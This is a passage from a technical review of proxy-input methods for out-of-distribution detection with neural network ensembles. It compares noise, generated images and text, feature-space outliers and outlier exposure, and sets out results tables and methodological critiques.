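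The proxies helped on real images as well as static, with the largest improvements among real images on textures and scenes. With VGG16BN, the AUC on textures rose by 0.13, the largest gain on any real test set for CIFAR-100. This may be because the widened Gaussian exaggerates fine detail far more than broad patterns, and close-up photographs of fabric or gravel are full of fine detail. Two of the three architectures gained nothing on house numbers, which are mostly smooth patches of colour.

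CIFAR-10 is the nearest OOD set for a model trained on CIFAR-100, since both contain small photographs of objects. On this pair, the AUC changed by −0.02, 0 and +0.01 across the three architectures, and the FPR95 of PreResNet164 rose from 0.57 to 0.67. When Tiulpin and Blaschko swapped the datasets, training on CIFAR-10 and testing on CIFAR-100, the AUC was unchanged for two architectures and fell from 0.92 to 0.91 for the third.

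Results were otherwise better when training on CIFAR-10, although the ordinary ensembles had less room to improve. The average AUC on real images rose by 0.01 to 0.02 for all three architectures, and the FPR95 fell by two or three percentage points. The AUC on Textures again rose most, from 0.90 to 0.96 with VGG16BN. The extra false alarms that PreResNet164 produced on CIFAR-100 did not appear.

Tiulpin and Blaschko acknowledge that even where the averages improved, the histograms of PreResNet164's uncertainty on CIFAR-100 and on images of scenes and house numbers still overlap significantly. They add that the model no longer makes a large number of overconfident predictions on the OOD images.

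### How much depends on a weak baseline

The 20-layer PreResNet20 gained little from the method, but an ordinary ensemble of 11 such networks did almost as well as the greedy PreResNet164 ensemble. Its average AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the greedy PreResNet164 ensemble and 0.79 for the ordinary one. On real images alone, its AUC was 0.83, slightly above that of the greedy PreResNet164 ensemble, and its FPR95 was 0.55, compared with 0.60.

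Most of the headline gain for PreResNet164, a deep network, therefore brought its ensemble up to the level that a much shallower network reached without any disagreement term. The gain still has value, because engineers use deep networks for their accuracy and would like good uncertainty estimates from the same model. But its size depends heavily on how badly the ordinary ensemble did, especially on noise.

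Adding more ordinary members is another way to improve the baseline. Because the greedy method takes nearly twice as long to train, the same budget would buy an ordinary ensemble of about 20 networks instead of 11. Tiulpin and Blaschko did not run that comparison, but their tests of smaller PreResNet164 ensembles give some idea of the outcome. On LSUN, they found these AUCs:

| Members | CIFAR-10, ordinary → greedy | CIFAR-100, ordinary → greedy |
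|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.86 → 0.87 |

For models trained on CIFAR-10, extra members hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, and three greedy members did better than 11 ordinary ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the disagreement term adds something that more members would not. For models trained on CIFAR-100, the ordinary ensemble kept improving as it grew, and 20 ordinary members might well have matched the 11 greedy ones, though they would take nearly twice as long to make each prediction.

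### Handwritten digits

Ordinary ensembles failed most severely on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tiulpin and Blaschko trained ensembles of 3 to 15 networks with eight layers each, using three random seeds. In an extreme case of uncertainty collapse, the ordinary ensemble with five members had an AUC of 0.02 on Bernoulli noise, so its members almost always disagreed more on a digit than on a noise image.

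Adding members did not reliably help. The AUC on Bernoulli noise fell from 0.45 with 9 members to 0.18 with 15. The greedy ensembles scored 1.00 at every size.

The gains on MNIST also extended to real images. With three-member ensembles, the AUC rose from 0.41 to 1.00 on textures and from 0.89 to 0.99 on pictures of clothing. Neither closely resembles the proxies, but both are far from handwritten digits. The greedy ensembles did no better than ordinary ones on Omniglot, the nearest OOD set, which contains handwritten characters from other alphabets. Both scored 0.98 or 0.99.

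These results come from an unusually shallow network. Tiulpin and Blaschko also tried deeper ones, such as PreResNet20, but found that they already gave nearly perfect scores on MNIST. If those scores include OOD detection, most users could avoid the failure that the method fixes here by using a deeper network.

### The cost on ordinary inputs

Tiulpin and Blaschko found little change in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested PreResNet164 and VGG16BN on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, and found no statistically significant difference between the greedy and ordinary ensembles. They present this as a check that the method does no harm, but it also means that the method did not measurably improve predictions on corrupted photographs.

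The cost was clearer on SVHN:

| Architecture | Error rate (%) | NLL × 100 | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet164 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 2.34 → 3.16 | 0.25 → 0.81 |
| VGG16BN | 0.60 → 0.75 | 2.71 → 3.94 | 0.18 → 0.95 |
| WideResNet28x10 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 2.53 → 2.87 | 0.43 → 0.46 |

With VGG16BN, errors rose by a quarter, NLL rose by 45%, and the calibration error became five times as large. The absolute values were still small, since more than 99% of predictions remained correct. But OOD detection had almost no room to improve, because the ordinary ensembles already had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 on every OOD set. For the VGG16BN ensemble, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-100 images even rose from 2% to 5%.

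The rule for choosing λ should have prevented this. Tiulpin and Blaschko counted in-distribution performance as harmed if the ranges of one standard error around the two means did not overlap. On SVHN, the accuracy ranges do not overlap for any of the three architectures, so λ = 1 was too high by this rule.

### Weaknesses of the design

Tiulpin and Blaschko chose λ on the in-distribution test set without using any OOD images, so this choice should not have inflated the detection results. The widening factor is more of a concern because they do not say which data they used to find that α = 5 worked well. If they judged it by detection on some of the test sets they report, the results would be somewhat optimistic, particularly on noise.

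The experiments also lack controls that would show which part of the method matters. Unlike the ordinary ensembles, the greedy ones have a disagreement term and process a second batch of images at every step. A comparison with unwidened noise, or with a different reward on the same proxies, would have separated the effect of the widened Gaussian from that of the loss. The paper's one alternative proxy set, CIFAR-10 photographs, changes the source of the images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of widening.

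Mutual information is a natural way to measure disagreement, but it is not always the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) compares a single WideResNet, scored by the entropy of its prediction, with an ordinary ensemble of five, scored by mutual information, all trained on CIFAR-100. The single network had the higher AUC on TinyImageNet (0.828 against 0.807), Places365 (0.794 against 0.777) and SVHN (0.840 against 0.823). The widened Gaussian gave this architecture a similar gain on real images, averaging 0.02. An engineer who only wants to flag unfamiliar photographs might therefore have done as well by switching to a different score.

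The same experiments suggest that ordinary ensembles do not always fail on noise. Steger and colleagues' ensemble of five WideResNets had an AUC of 0.999 on randomly generated noise, whereas Tiulpin and Blaschko's ordinary WideResNet ensembles scored between 0.72 and 0.97 on their three kinds of noise. Steger and colleagues trained their networks for 300 passes through the data instead of 100 and limited how sharply the layers could respond to changes in the input, and the noise may have differed too. Whatever the reason, the large gains on synthetic images partly reflect the particular networks that Tiulpin and Blaschko trained.

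Tiulpin and Blaschko acknowledge that they did not compare their method with other ways of building ensembles, including batch ensembles, whose members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) later supported their choice of baseline on this point, reporting that ordinary deep ensembles beat batch ensembles in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection on CIFAR-10, its corrupted version and SVHN. Tiulpin and Blaschko also left out earlier methods that train members to differ as functions, arguing that those methods avoid standard training techniques such as batch normalisation and data augmentation.

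### Later comparisons

Tiulpin and Blaschko published the full paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022. No one seems to have independently replicated its results since, so the evidence for the widened Gaussian still comes from one research group. Later studies of ensemble diversity give some idea of whether the method's gains on real images are large.

In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) compared several methods that need no proxy inputs, using ensembles of five 18-layer networks. Their own method penalises members for relying on the same regions of an image. On CIFAR-100 it raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.837 on near OOD images and from 0.806 to 0.824 on far ones. On CIFAR-10 both gains were about 0.01. Tiulpin and Blaschko used different test sets, networks and scores, so these results don't show which method is better. But the gains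 are similar in size to the 0.01 to 0.04 that the widened Gaussian produced on real images, and the widened Gaussian has no obvious advantage over methods that use only the training data.

Dereka and colleagues also tested negative correlation learning, which rewards varied predictions on the training images. It changed the AUC by less than 0.003 in all four of these comparisons. Rewarding disagreement on the widened Gaussian had a larger effect for most architectures, which is some support for moving the reward away from the training data.

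In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (July 2026), Gillis and Spadon found a similar gap between near and far inputs without using noise. They trained 32 small output heads on one frozen network and penalised correlations between the heads' internal activations. Compared with making the heads' weights point in different directions, this raised the AUC of a WideResNet trained on half of the CIFAR-10 classes from 0.922 to 0.946 on house numbers, but only from 0.878 to 0.881 on the classes left out of training. With a weaker network, the gains were closer together, at 0.020 and 0.015. The small effect on near OOD images is therefore not unique to noise proxies, although training on noise does little to make the members learn anything that would help there.

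Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, reward ensemble members for having different internal features, including on synthetic outliers. They report better detection of both synthetic and real outliers with no loss of accuracy. Because their reward acts on features instead of outputs, this is at best indirect support for the widened Gaussian.

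The closest later test is less encouraging. Steger and colleagues froze all but the last layer of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, then trained ten versions of that layer with a reward for disagreeing on chosen proxy inputs. One set of proxies was randomly generated noise images. The table compares the AUCs with those of the same ensemble trained without the reward.

| OOD test set | No proxies | Noise as proxies |
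|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.888 | 0.857 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| Places365 | 0.903 | 0.850 |
| Textures | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | 0.931 | 0.897 |

After training on noise, the ensemble detected noise perfectly but detected every kind of real image less well, by 0.03 on average. In Tiulpin and Blaschko's experiments, detection of real images mostly improved a little. The frozen layers may explain the difference. When all of a network's weights are trained, it can develop new features that respond to noise, so that disagreement on noise doesn't affect how it treats photographs. Ten output layers on a frozen network can disagree only through features that the photographs also use. If this is right, the widened Gaussian would be a poor choice for ensembles that share one pretrained network to need less compute, but no one has tested it on them.

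## Proxy inputs made by uniform sampling, added noise and search

Besides sampling from a widened Gaussian, an engineer can make proxy inputs without collecting a second dataset by sampling uniformly across the whole input range, adding noise to the training examples, or searching for inputs near the edge of the data. Recent methods use a large pretrained image or text generator for the search. These approaches differ mainly in how closely their samples resemble inputs that the model might later receive.

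### Uniform sampling and its variants

MOD's loss rewards variance among members' predictions on proxy inputs, which are drawn uniformly from the range of possible values. For a table, each column gets a random number within its limits. For DNA, each base is equally likely. For an image, every pixel is drawn independently, so the samples look like television static. The method requires only the limits of each input, and drawing a sample takes almost no computation.

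A uniform sample can land right beside a training example, where the members ought to agree. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a variant, MOD-R, which gives each proxy a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = (sum of squared distances to the 5 nearest training inputs) / (largest such sum in the batch).

To save time, it searches for neighbours only in the current batch of training examples. Suppose the inputs are DNA sequences in the usual encoding, where each differing base adds 2 to the squared distance. If one proxy differs from each of its five nearest neighbours in two bases, its squared distances sum to 20. If another differs from each of its five in four bases, the sum is 40, so the first proxy gets half the weight of the second.

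The weights have little effect in high dimensions. Random 32 × 32 colour images are all nearly the same distance from any given photograph, so their weights would differ by only a few per cent and MOD-R would be almost the same as MOD.

Another variant, MOD-Adv, searches for places where the ensemble is falsely confident. It starts from a uniform sample and takes one gradient step towards lower disagreement,

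x ← x − δ · (gradient of the variance at x),

then rewards disagreement at the new point. The extra step can double the training time, and it only suits continuous inputs, since a DNA base cannot change by a small amount. The search also has a built-in hazard. Disagreement should be lowest near the training data, so a long search would tend to end there and reward disagreement on familiar inputs. A single step limits this risk, but in pixel space a single small step from static still gives static.

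### MOD's results on held-back data

Jain and colleagues tested ensembles of four networks on regression tasks. They made each OOD test set by holding back part of a dataset:

- **DNA binding.** There were 38 tasks, one for each protein. In one test they held back the 10% of sequences that bind most strongly. In another they held back sequences in which more than 80% of the bases are G or C, which for eight bases means at least seven. They trained on only 300 of the remaining sequences.
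- **Tables.** They used nine standard datasets from the UCI repository, held back the 5% of rows with the highest target values, and trained on 40% of the data.
- **Photographs.** The networks learned to predict a person's age from 2,000 pictures of men. The oldest 10% of people formed the OOD set.

The table gives the average OOD NLL for the DNA and age tasks. Adversarial training adds slightly altered training examples that the network predicts poorly, and MOD-in rewards variance on the training inputs.

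| Method | Strongest binders | GC-rich sequences | Oldest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.749 | −0.694 | 1.310 |
| With adversarial training | 0.744 | −0.701 | 1.235 |
| Negative correlation | 0.736 | −0.681 | 1.173 |
| MOD-in | 0.733 | −0.695 | 1.263 |
| MOD | 0.715 | −0.701 | 1.129 |
| MOD-R | 0.723 | −0.696 | 1.185 |
| MOD-Adv | – | – | 1.155 |

MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on all three. Its predictions were only slightly more accurate, with root-mean-square error falling from 0.284 to 0.280 on the strongest binders and from 0.388 to 0.375 on the oldest people. Most of the gain therefore came from better estimates of uncertainty, which the method is designed to improve.

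The DNA tasks suit uniform sampling unusually well. The space is so small that about one proxy in ten is one of the strongest binders, so training rewards disagreement on inputs that are also in the test set. The age result is more surprising, because random pixels look nothing like an old man's face. But negative correlation learning, which uses no proxies, achieved three quarters of the improvement.

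Most of these test sets are also unusual as OOD data, because Jain and colleagues chose them by target value. A strongly binding sequence may differ from a training sequence in a single base, but the training data contain no target values as high as its own. The ensemble therefore tends to predict too low, and wider predictions help regardless of the input. An ordinary ensemble with its variance rescaled on validation data would have been a useful control, but the baselines don't include one.

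The GC-rich sequences are the exception because they are defined by their inputs, but they were easy. The ordinary ensemble had a better NLL on them (−0.694) than on in-distribution sequences (−0.565). MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on these sequences for only 20 of the 38 proteins, compared with 26 for the strongest binders.

MOD had a better OOD NLL than the ordinary ensemble on six of the nine datasets. Among all seven methods, its average rank across the datasets was 4.2, behind negative correlation and adversarial training at about 4.0, and MOD-in and MOD-Adv at about 3.6. Only the ordinary ensemble, at 5.0, did worse. The published significance tests favour MOD more strongly than these ranks do because they combine one-sided tests, which give a lot of weight to a clear win and almost none to a loss. Against negative correlation learning, for example, MOD won on only four of the nine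 datasets, yet the combined p-value was 0.034.

Small differences between the variants probably mean little. MOD-in and negative correlation learning reward the same quantity on the same inputs, so their results should be nearly identical, but on the age task they differ by 0.09, which is half of MOD's improvement. That gap must come from tuning, implementation details or chance.

Jain and colleagues also used the ensembles for Bayesian optimisation, in which a model chooses which experiments to run next. The aim was to find the DNA sequence that binds most strongly to each protein. Starting from 200 sequences outside the top 10%, the ensemble chose 10 more in each of 30 rounds, picking those with the highest value of

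mean prediction + standard deviation of the members' predictions.

If an ensemble is falsely confident about a region, the search will not explore it. After 30 rounds, MOD's best sequence was closer to the true optimum than the ordinary ensemble's for 26 of the 38 proteins, and closer than negative correlation learning's for 20. This is a more practical test than NLL because the ensemble's disagreement determines what it learns next.

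### Noise added to training inputs

Noise contrastive priors, the method of Hafner and colleagues, place proxies around the training data on the hypothesis that uncertainty will spread outward from there. Each proxy is a training input plus random noise, x̃ = x + ε. For categories, the method instead switches some features to a different value at random. The loss is

−log p(y | x) + γ · KL( wide prior ‖ model's prediction at x̃ ),

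averaged over the training data and the noise. The wide prior is a Gaussian centred on the original label y, so the model learns to keep its best guess while becoming less sure of it.

One advantage of this loss over a disagreement term is that the KL divergence is smallest when the prediction has exactly the spread the user chose, whereas MOD's reward keeps growing as members move apart. The loss also penalizes overconfidence far more than caution. If the means agree, the penalty is about 47 when the model's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, but only 1.8 when it is ten times the prior's.

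Hafner and colleagues used single networks rather than an ensemble. Their main model has a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, and they apply the KL term to the distribution of its predicted mean. They also tried an ordinary network with an extra output that learns to recognise noisy inputs.

Their main test was active learning, where the model chooses which examples to have labelled. The task was to predict flight delays from eight variables. The model began with 10 labelled flights and chose 10 more every 50 passes through its data, from a pool of 700,000. The chance of choosing a flight was proportional to

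(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance)².

A flight whose epistemic variance was three times its noise variance was therefore 16 times as likely to be chosen as one with no epistemic variance. The test set contained 100,000 later flights.

The Bayesian network's NLL on the flights it had seen was similar with and without the noise term. On the test flights, the models without the term overfitted and their NLL got steadily worse, while the models with it did significantly better. The Bayesian network with the noise term also had the lowest prediction error.

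The amount of noise mattered little. Hafner and colleagues tried Gaussian and uniform noise with ten variances from 0.1 to 1.0. The term reduced the Bayesian network's prediction error at every setting and gave the best NLL whenever the variance was below 0.6. The network with the extra output was more sensitive to the amount of noise, since less noise improved its NLL but increased its error.

The advantage disappeared when Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000 flights. The Bayesian network scored an NLL of 4.38 with or without the noise term, and so did the network with the extra output. Prediction error was 24.7 minutes with the term and 24.6 without it. They point out that uncertainty estimates matter less when there is plenty of data similar to the test set. Noise contrastive priors helped most when labels were scarce. The evidence that they are robust to the noise size comes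 from tasks with at most eight inputs.

Noise is harder to use with images, because adding independent noise to every pixel of a photograph gives a grainy copy whose correct label has not changed. Hafner and colleagues suggested correlated noise for images, such as mixup, which blends two training images, but they did not test it. Mixup did badly in a later comparison of outliers for object detection, described below.

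### A generator trained against the classifier

Instead of adding random noise, one can train a network to find the edge of the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, adapt the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their generator minimises

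β · KL( uniform ‖ classifier's prediction ) + log(1 − D(x)),

where D(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to x being real. The KL term pushes the generator towards images that the classifier cannot assign to any class. The other term keeps them close to real images. Images that satisfy both should lie just outside the training data. The classifier trains at the same time and learns to give every class equal probability on them.

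They justify sampling near the data with a two-dimensional example. When they scattered 100 proxies over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident near the data. When they put the same number in a square 40 units wide, with less than a sixth of the area, it was confident only around the training points, even when tested across the larger square. Vernekar and colleagues found the opposite when they packed proxies tightly around the data. One possible reason is that proxies filling a square constrain the classifier over a much wider band than a thin layer does.

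With a 13-layer network, the method helped classifiers detect scenes from the LSUN dataset as OOD. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, it raised the share of scenes flagged from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of house numbers and from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. However, Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and reported the best test result. This partly defeats the purpose of proxies, because engineers with 1,000 examples of the OOD data they expect could train on them.

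Adversarial training of this kind is also unreliable. Vernekar and colleagues suspect the loss is the cause, since it favors images that confuse the classifier but does not require them to be varied or to surround the data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same gaps in two dimensions, even after much tuning. In later comparisons, GAN proxies often made results worse.

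### Outliers in feature space

Virtual outlier synthesis (*VOS*; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) samples outliers in a network's feature space instead of generating images. It fits a Gaussian to each class in the last layer of features, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then draws 10,000 samples from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one. It refits the Gaussians as the features change during training.

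The network then learns to separate real features from these outliers by their energy,

E = −log Σ e^{f_k},

where f₁, …, f_K are the class scores. Energy is low when at least one score is high, as it should be for familiar inputs, and high when all are low.

VOS and the widened Gaussian both start from a Gaussian fitted to the data, but the widened Gaussian places its samples much farther out. In the earlier example with 512 features, the data lay about 23 standard deviations from the mean and the widened samples about 113. The least likely of 10,000 VOS draws would lie at about 25, only just outside the data. VOS also uses the full covariance, so its outliers keep the correlations between features, whereas samples from a widened Gaussian fitted to the pixels of photographs look like static.

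Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers for a detector of everyday objects, which had to flag unfamiliar objects from the COCO dataset:

| Outliers used in training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 0.837 |
| GAN images | 0.837 |
| Mixup images | 0.612–0.640 |
| Training features with added noise | 0.680 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |
| Real photographs | 0.902 |

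Plain Gaussian noise gave almost half of VOS's improvement. Making outliers by adding noise to training features worked much worse than using no outliers, presumably because many of the noisy features still looked ordinary and the network had to treat them as outliers. This suggests that the success of noise contrastive priors in small regression tasks may not carry over to classifiers. VOS nearly matched the result of using real photographs as outliers, although those photographs came from a dataset related to the test images only by subject.

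On CIFAR-10, VOS reduced the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9% for one architecture and from 27.4% to 22.5% for another, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did less well on harder datasets, as the comparison in the next part shows. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) continues this line of work with the same kind of energy loss.

VOS feeds artificial feature vectors into the network near the top, so however they are sampled, they cannot directly train the lower layers to detect anything new. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, no outlier in feature space will separate them. Independently trained ensemble members also have no common feature space, so they cannot share these outliers.

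### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Models such as Stable Diffusion can make realistic pictures of almost anything, including objects that resemble a classifier's training classes without belonging to them. Every member of an ensemble can process these pictures.

Dream-OOD, an earlier method by some of the researchers behind VOS, samples unlikely points in a feature space that matches a diffusion model's text input, then turns them into images. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses its points more deliberately, starting with the 5% of training features that need the fewest small steps before the classifier changes its prediction. It pushes each one across the decision boundary and two steps beyond, then uses Stable Diffusion to turn it into an image. The classifier trains on 100,000 of these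 images with an energy loss like that of VOS.

The table gives their average FPR95 for several sources of outliers. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and NPOS is a version of VOS that does not assume Gaussian features.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 80.2% | 48.7% |
| GAN images | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
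| NPOS | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |

BOOD leads by a wide margin on CIFAR-100 but only a small one on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, where VOS did not help. The GAN made detection worse on both datasets and cut classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 70.1%.

Pushing the features across the boundary is essential. When Liao and colleagues turned the boundary features into images without this push, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 99.6% and the AUC only 0.08. The detector generally rated OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution ones, presumably because it had been trained to treat pictures of the known classes as OOD. Proxies too close to the data can thus do far more damage than pure noise, from which the network at worst learns little.

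*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers the diffusion process by nudging the unfinished image at each step towards higher energy, or away from the nearest training images in feature space. Small nudges leave the image in distribution and large ones make it too easy to recognise as out-of-distribution, so the method mixes images from 25 combinations of settings. On ImageNet-100, its average FPR95 was 17.7%, half of BOOD's.

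Much of that lead comes from a new way of scoring test images. With the ordinary energy score, the FPR95 was 30.8%. The new score combines energy with distance in feature space, and weights the two by comparing the whole test set with in-distribution data. Scoring even one image therefore requires a collection of test images, which a deployed model may not have.

Training on generated images works poorly for detecting close-up textures. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD and BOOD wrongly accepted more than half of the texture images, while a simple measure of distance in feature space, which uses no outliers, accepted 13%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion's trouble producing images with features similar to those textures. Liao and colleagues also expect trouble when the task is far from the diffusion model's own training data, as medical scans might be.

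These methods don't require collecting a second dataset, but they depend on one indirectly. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of photographs, and some of what it learned reaches the classifier through the generated images. These methods also take much more computation than drawing noise. BOOD took about 16.7 hours in all, including 7.5 hours to generate the images.

The approach is spreading to other tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to replace some of the objects in street photographs with strange ones and trains a detector to recognise these as an extra class. The detector also assigned real unfamiliar objects to this class.

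All of these studies train a single network to flag outliers. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, come closer to this report's subject by rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing on images generated by a diffusion model. They train the diffusion model only on the task's own data.

The aim was to stop networks from relying on a single easy feature. In one dataset of faces, age, gender and ethnicity always varied together, so a classifier could use any of them. All 100 networks in an ordinary ensemble relied on ethnicity. A diffusion model trained on the same 1,634 faces produced some new combinations, such as a female child. Rewarding disagreement on 3,000 of these generated faces led up to 23% of the networks to rely on another feature, compared with up to 38% when real faces that broke the pattern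 were used.

The members' average accuracy on ordinary faces fell from 92% to 82% in the run with the most switching. With a variance reward like MOD's, it fell to 76%. The method also depended on how long the diffusion model trained, because its images were poor after too little training and mostly reproduced the combinations it had seen after too much. Scimeca and colleagues measured which features the members used, so it remains unclear whether this kind of disagreement gives better warnings on unfamiliar inputs.

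### Text from language models

Noise works badly for text, since a random string of words is gibberish that any model can recognise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) instead used the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 to write the proxies. For near OOD text, the prompt included in-distribution examples. For far OOD text, the model first wrote a few examples, which then guided it in writing more. They trained a smaller language model to sort text into two ordinary classes and a third for OOD text.

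The table compares FPR95 for generated proxies, real training data from the OOD source, and the best of four standard scores that use no proxies.

| In-distribution text | OOD text | No proxies | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Other toxic statements | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
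| Unethical requests and replies | Other harms, first pair | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical requests and replies | Other harms, second pair | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated text worked as well as real data for far OOD inputs and clearly worse for near ones, but it always worked better than no proxies. On the first pair of other harms, generated text also reduced accuracy on ordinary text from 83.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on in-distribution text differs between test sets, so Abbas and colleagues seem to have trained a separate detector for each. If so, the perfect scores are for kinds of text that someone had anticipated, and a detector for unexpected text would need proxies on many subjects at once.

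Language models can also generate proxies for other data that contain text. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) uses them for networks of linked documents and reports that even a few invented documents significantly improved detection.

### Choosing a source

| Source | Where the samples fall | Cost | Suitable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Anywhere in the input range | Almost none | Small tables, short sequences |
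| Widened Gaussian | Around the data, and far outside it in high dimensions | Almost none | Small tables |
| Noise added to training inputs | Close to each training example | Almost none | Tables, sequences |
| Adversarial generator | Along parts of the data's edge | Two extra networks, much tuning | Images, unreliably |
| VOS | Just outside each class, in feature space | Low | Any data, but one network at a time |
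| Diffusion model | Among realistic images, near the known classes | Hours of computation | Images |
| Language model | Wherever the prompt directs | Running a large model | Text |

For a table with a few columns, the methods that need little compute are probably enough, because a few thousand samples can fill the space. With more columns, uniform sampling has the same problem as the widened Gaussian. It draws each column independently, so most rows are impossible combinations, such as a two-metre person who weighs 20 kilograms, and the ensemble may learn to disagree only on those. Added noise preserves more of the relations between columns if it is small.

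Uniform sampling suits short sequences better than long ones. It covered the eight-base DNA sequences almost completely, but there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100 bases, and a random one is unlikely to resemble a real gene. Changing a few bases of a real sequence gives something much closer to what a laboratory might test next. However, many of these changes may not affect the correct answer, and the ensemble members should still agree on those sequences.

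For images and text, the generated proxies have the best results so far. But nearly all of those results come from single networks that learned to put outliers in a separate category, and such a network can succeed by recognising whatever the outliers have in common. An ensemble that learns to disagree on generated images could take the same shortcut. Its members could learn to disagree when they detect subtle traces of the diffusion process, which real photographs don't have.

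## Real unlabelled data as proxy inputs

Real photographs and sentences are easy to collect in bulk, and they contain no generator artifacts that an ensemble could learn to rely on. Results depend heavily on the choice of dataset.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name. They take a trained classifier and fine-tune it on two batches at once, one from the training data and one from an auxiliary dataset. The loss is

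average of −log f_y(x) over training data + λ · average of H(U, f(x′)) over auxiliary data,

where f_y(x) is the probability given to the correct class and H(U, f) = −(1/K) Σ log f_k is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution over K classes. With ten classes, this second term is smallest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%. It rises to 6.12 when one class gets 99% and the others share the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

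The outlier exposure term has a minimum, whereas a reward for disagreement can grow without limit. But if every member of an ensemble learns the same fixed target, an even spread of probability on unfamiliar inputs, the members agree there and their mutual information is zero. A user would have to score inputs by the entropy of the average prediction instead. Outlier exposure therefore shows which data teach a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it is only indirect evidence about teaching members to disagree on them.

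Classifiers of small images used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, as auxiliary data. Classifiers of larger photographs used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from ImageNet-22K, so that no auxiliary image would reappear in a test. They also chose λ on validation sets separate from the test sets.

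The table gives the average share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. The detector scores each image by the classifier's highest class probability.

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
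| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Text classifiers improved as much. At a threshold that detects 90% of OOD text, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a newsgroup post classifier and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a film review classifier.

The auxiliary data did not have to look like the test data. Fine-tuning the house-number classifier with natural images made it better at flagging emojis, with false alarms falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. Training with photographs also helped the CIFAR-10 classifier reject static, reducing its false alarms from 47.6% to 0.5% on noise in which each value takes one of two levels. In the experiments with the widened Gaussian, training with static was much less effective for rejecting photographs.

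Outlier exposure also improved detection with a model that estimates the density of images. After training on CIFAR-10, the model gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, so using density to detect the house numbers gave an AUC of 0.158, far below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a loss that requires a fixed gap between the log-densities of training images and outliers, and the AUC rose to 0.758. On CIFAR-100, the test set most similar to CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.524 to 0.685, which is still poor.

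### Why noisy copies of the training images failed

Hendrycks and colleagues tried using training images with added noise as outliers, which would avoid the need to collect a second dataset. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input. They conclude that adding Gaussian noise to the training data does not teach a network to generalise when the data are complex.

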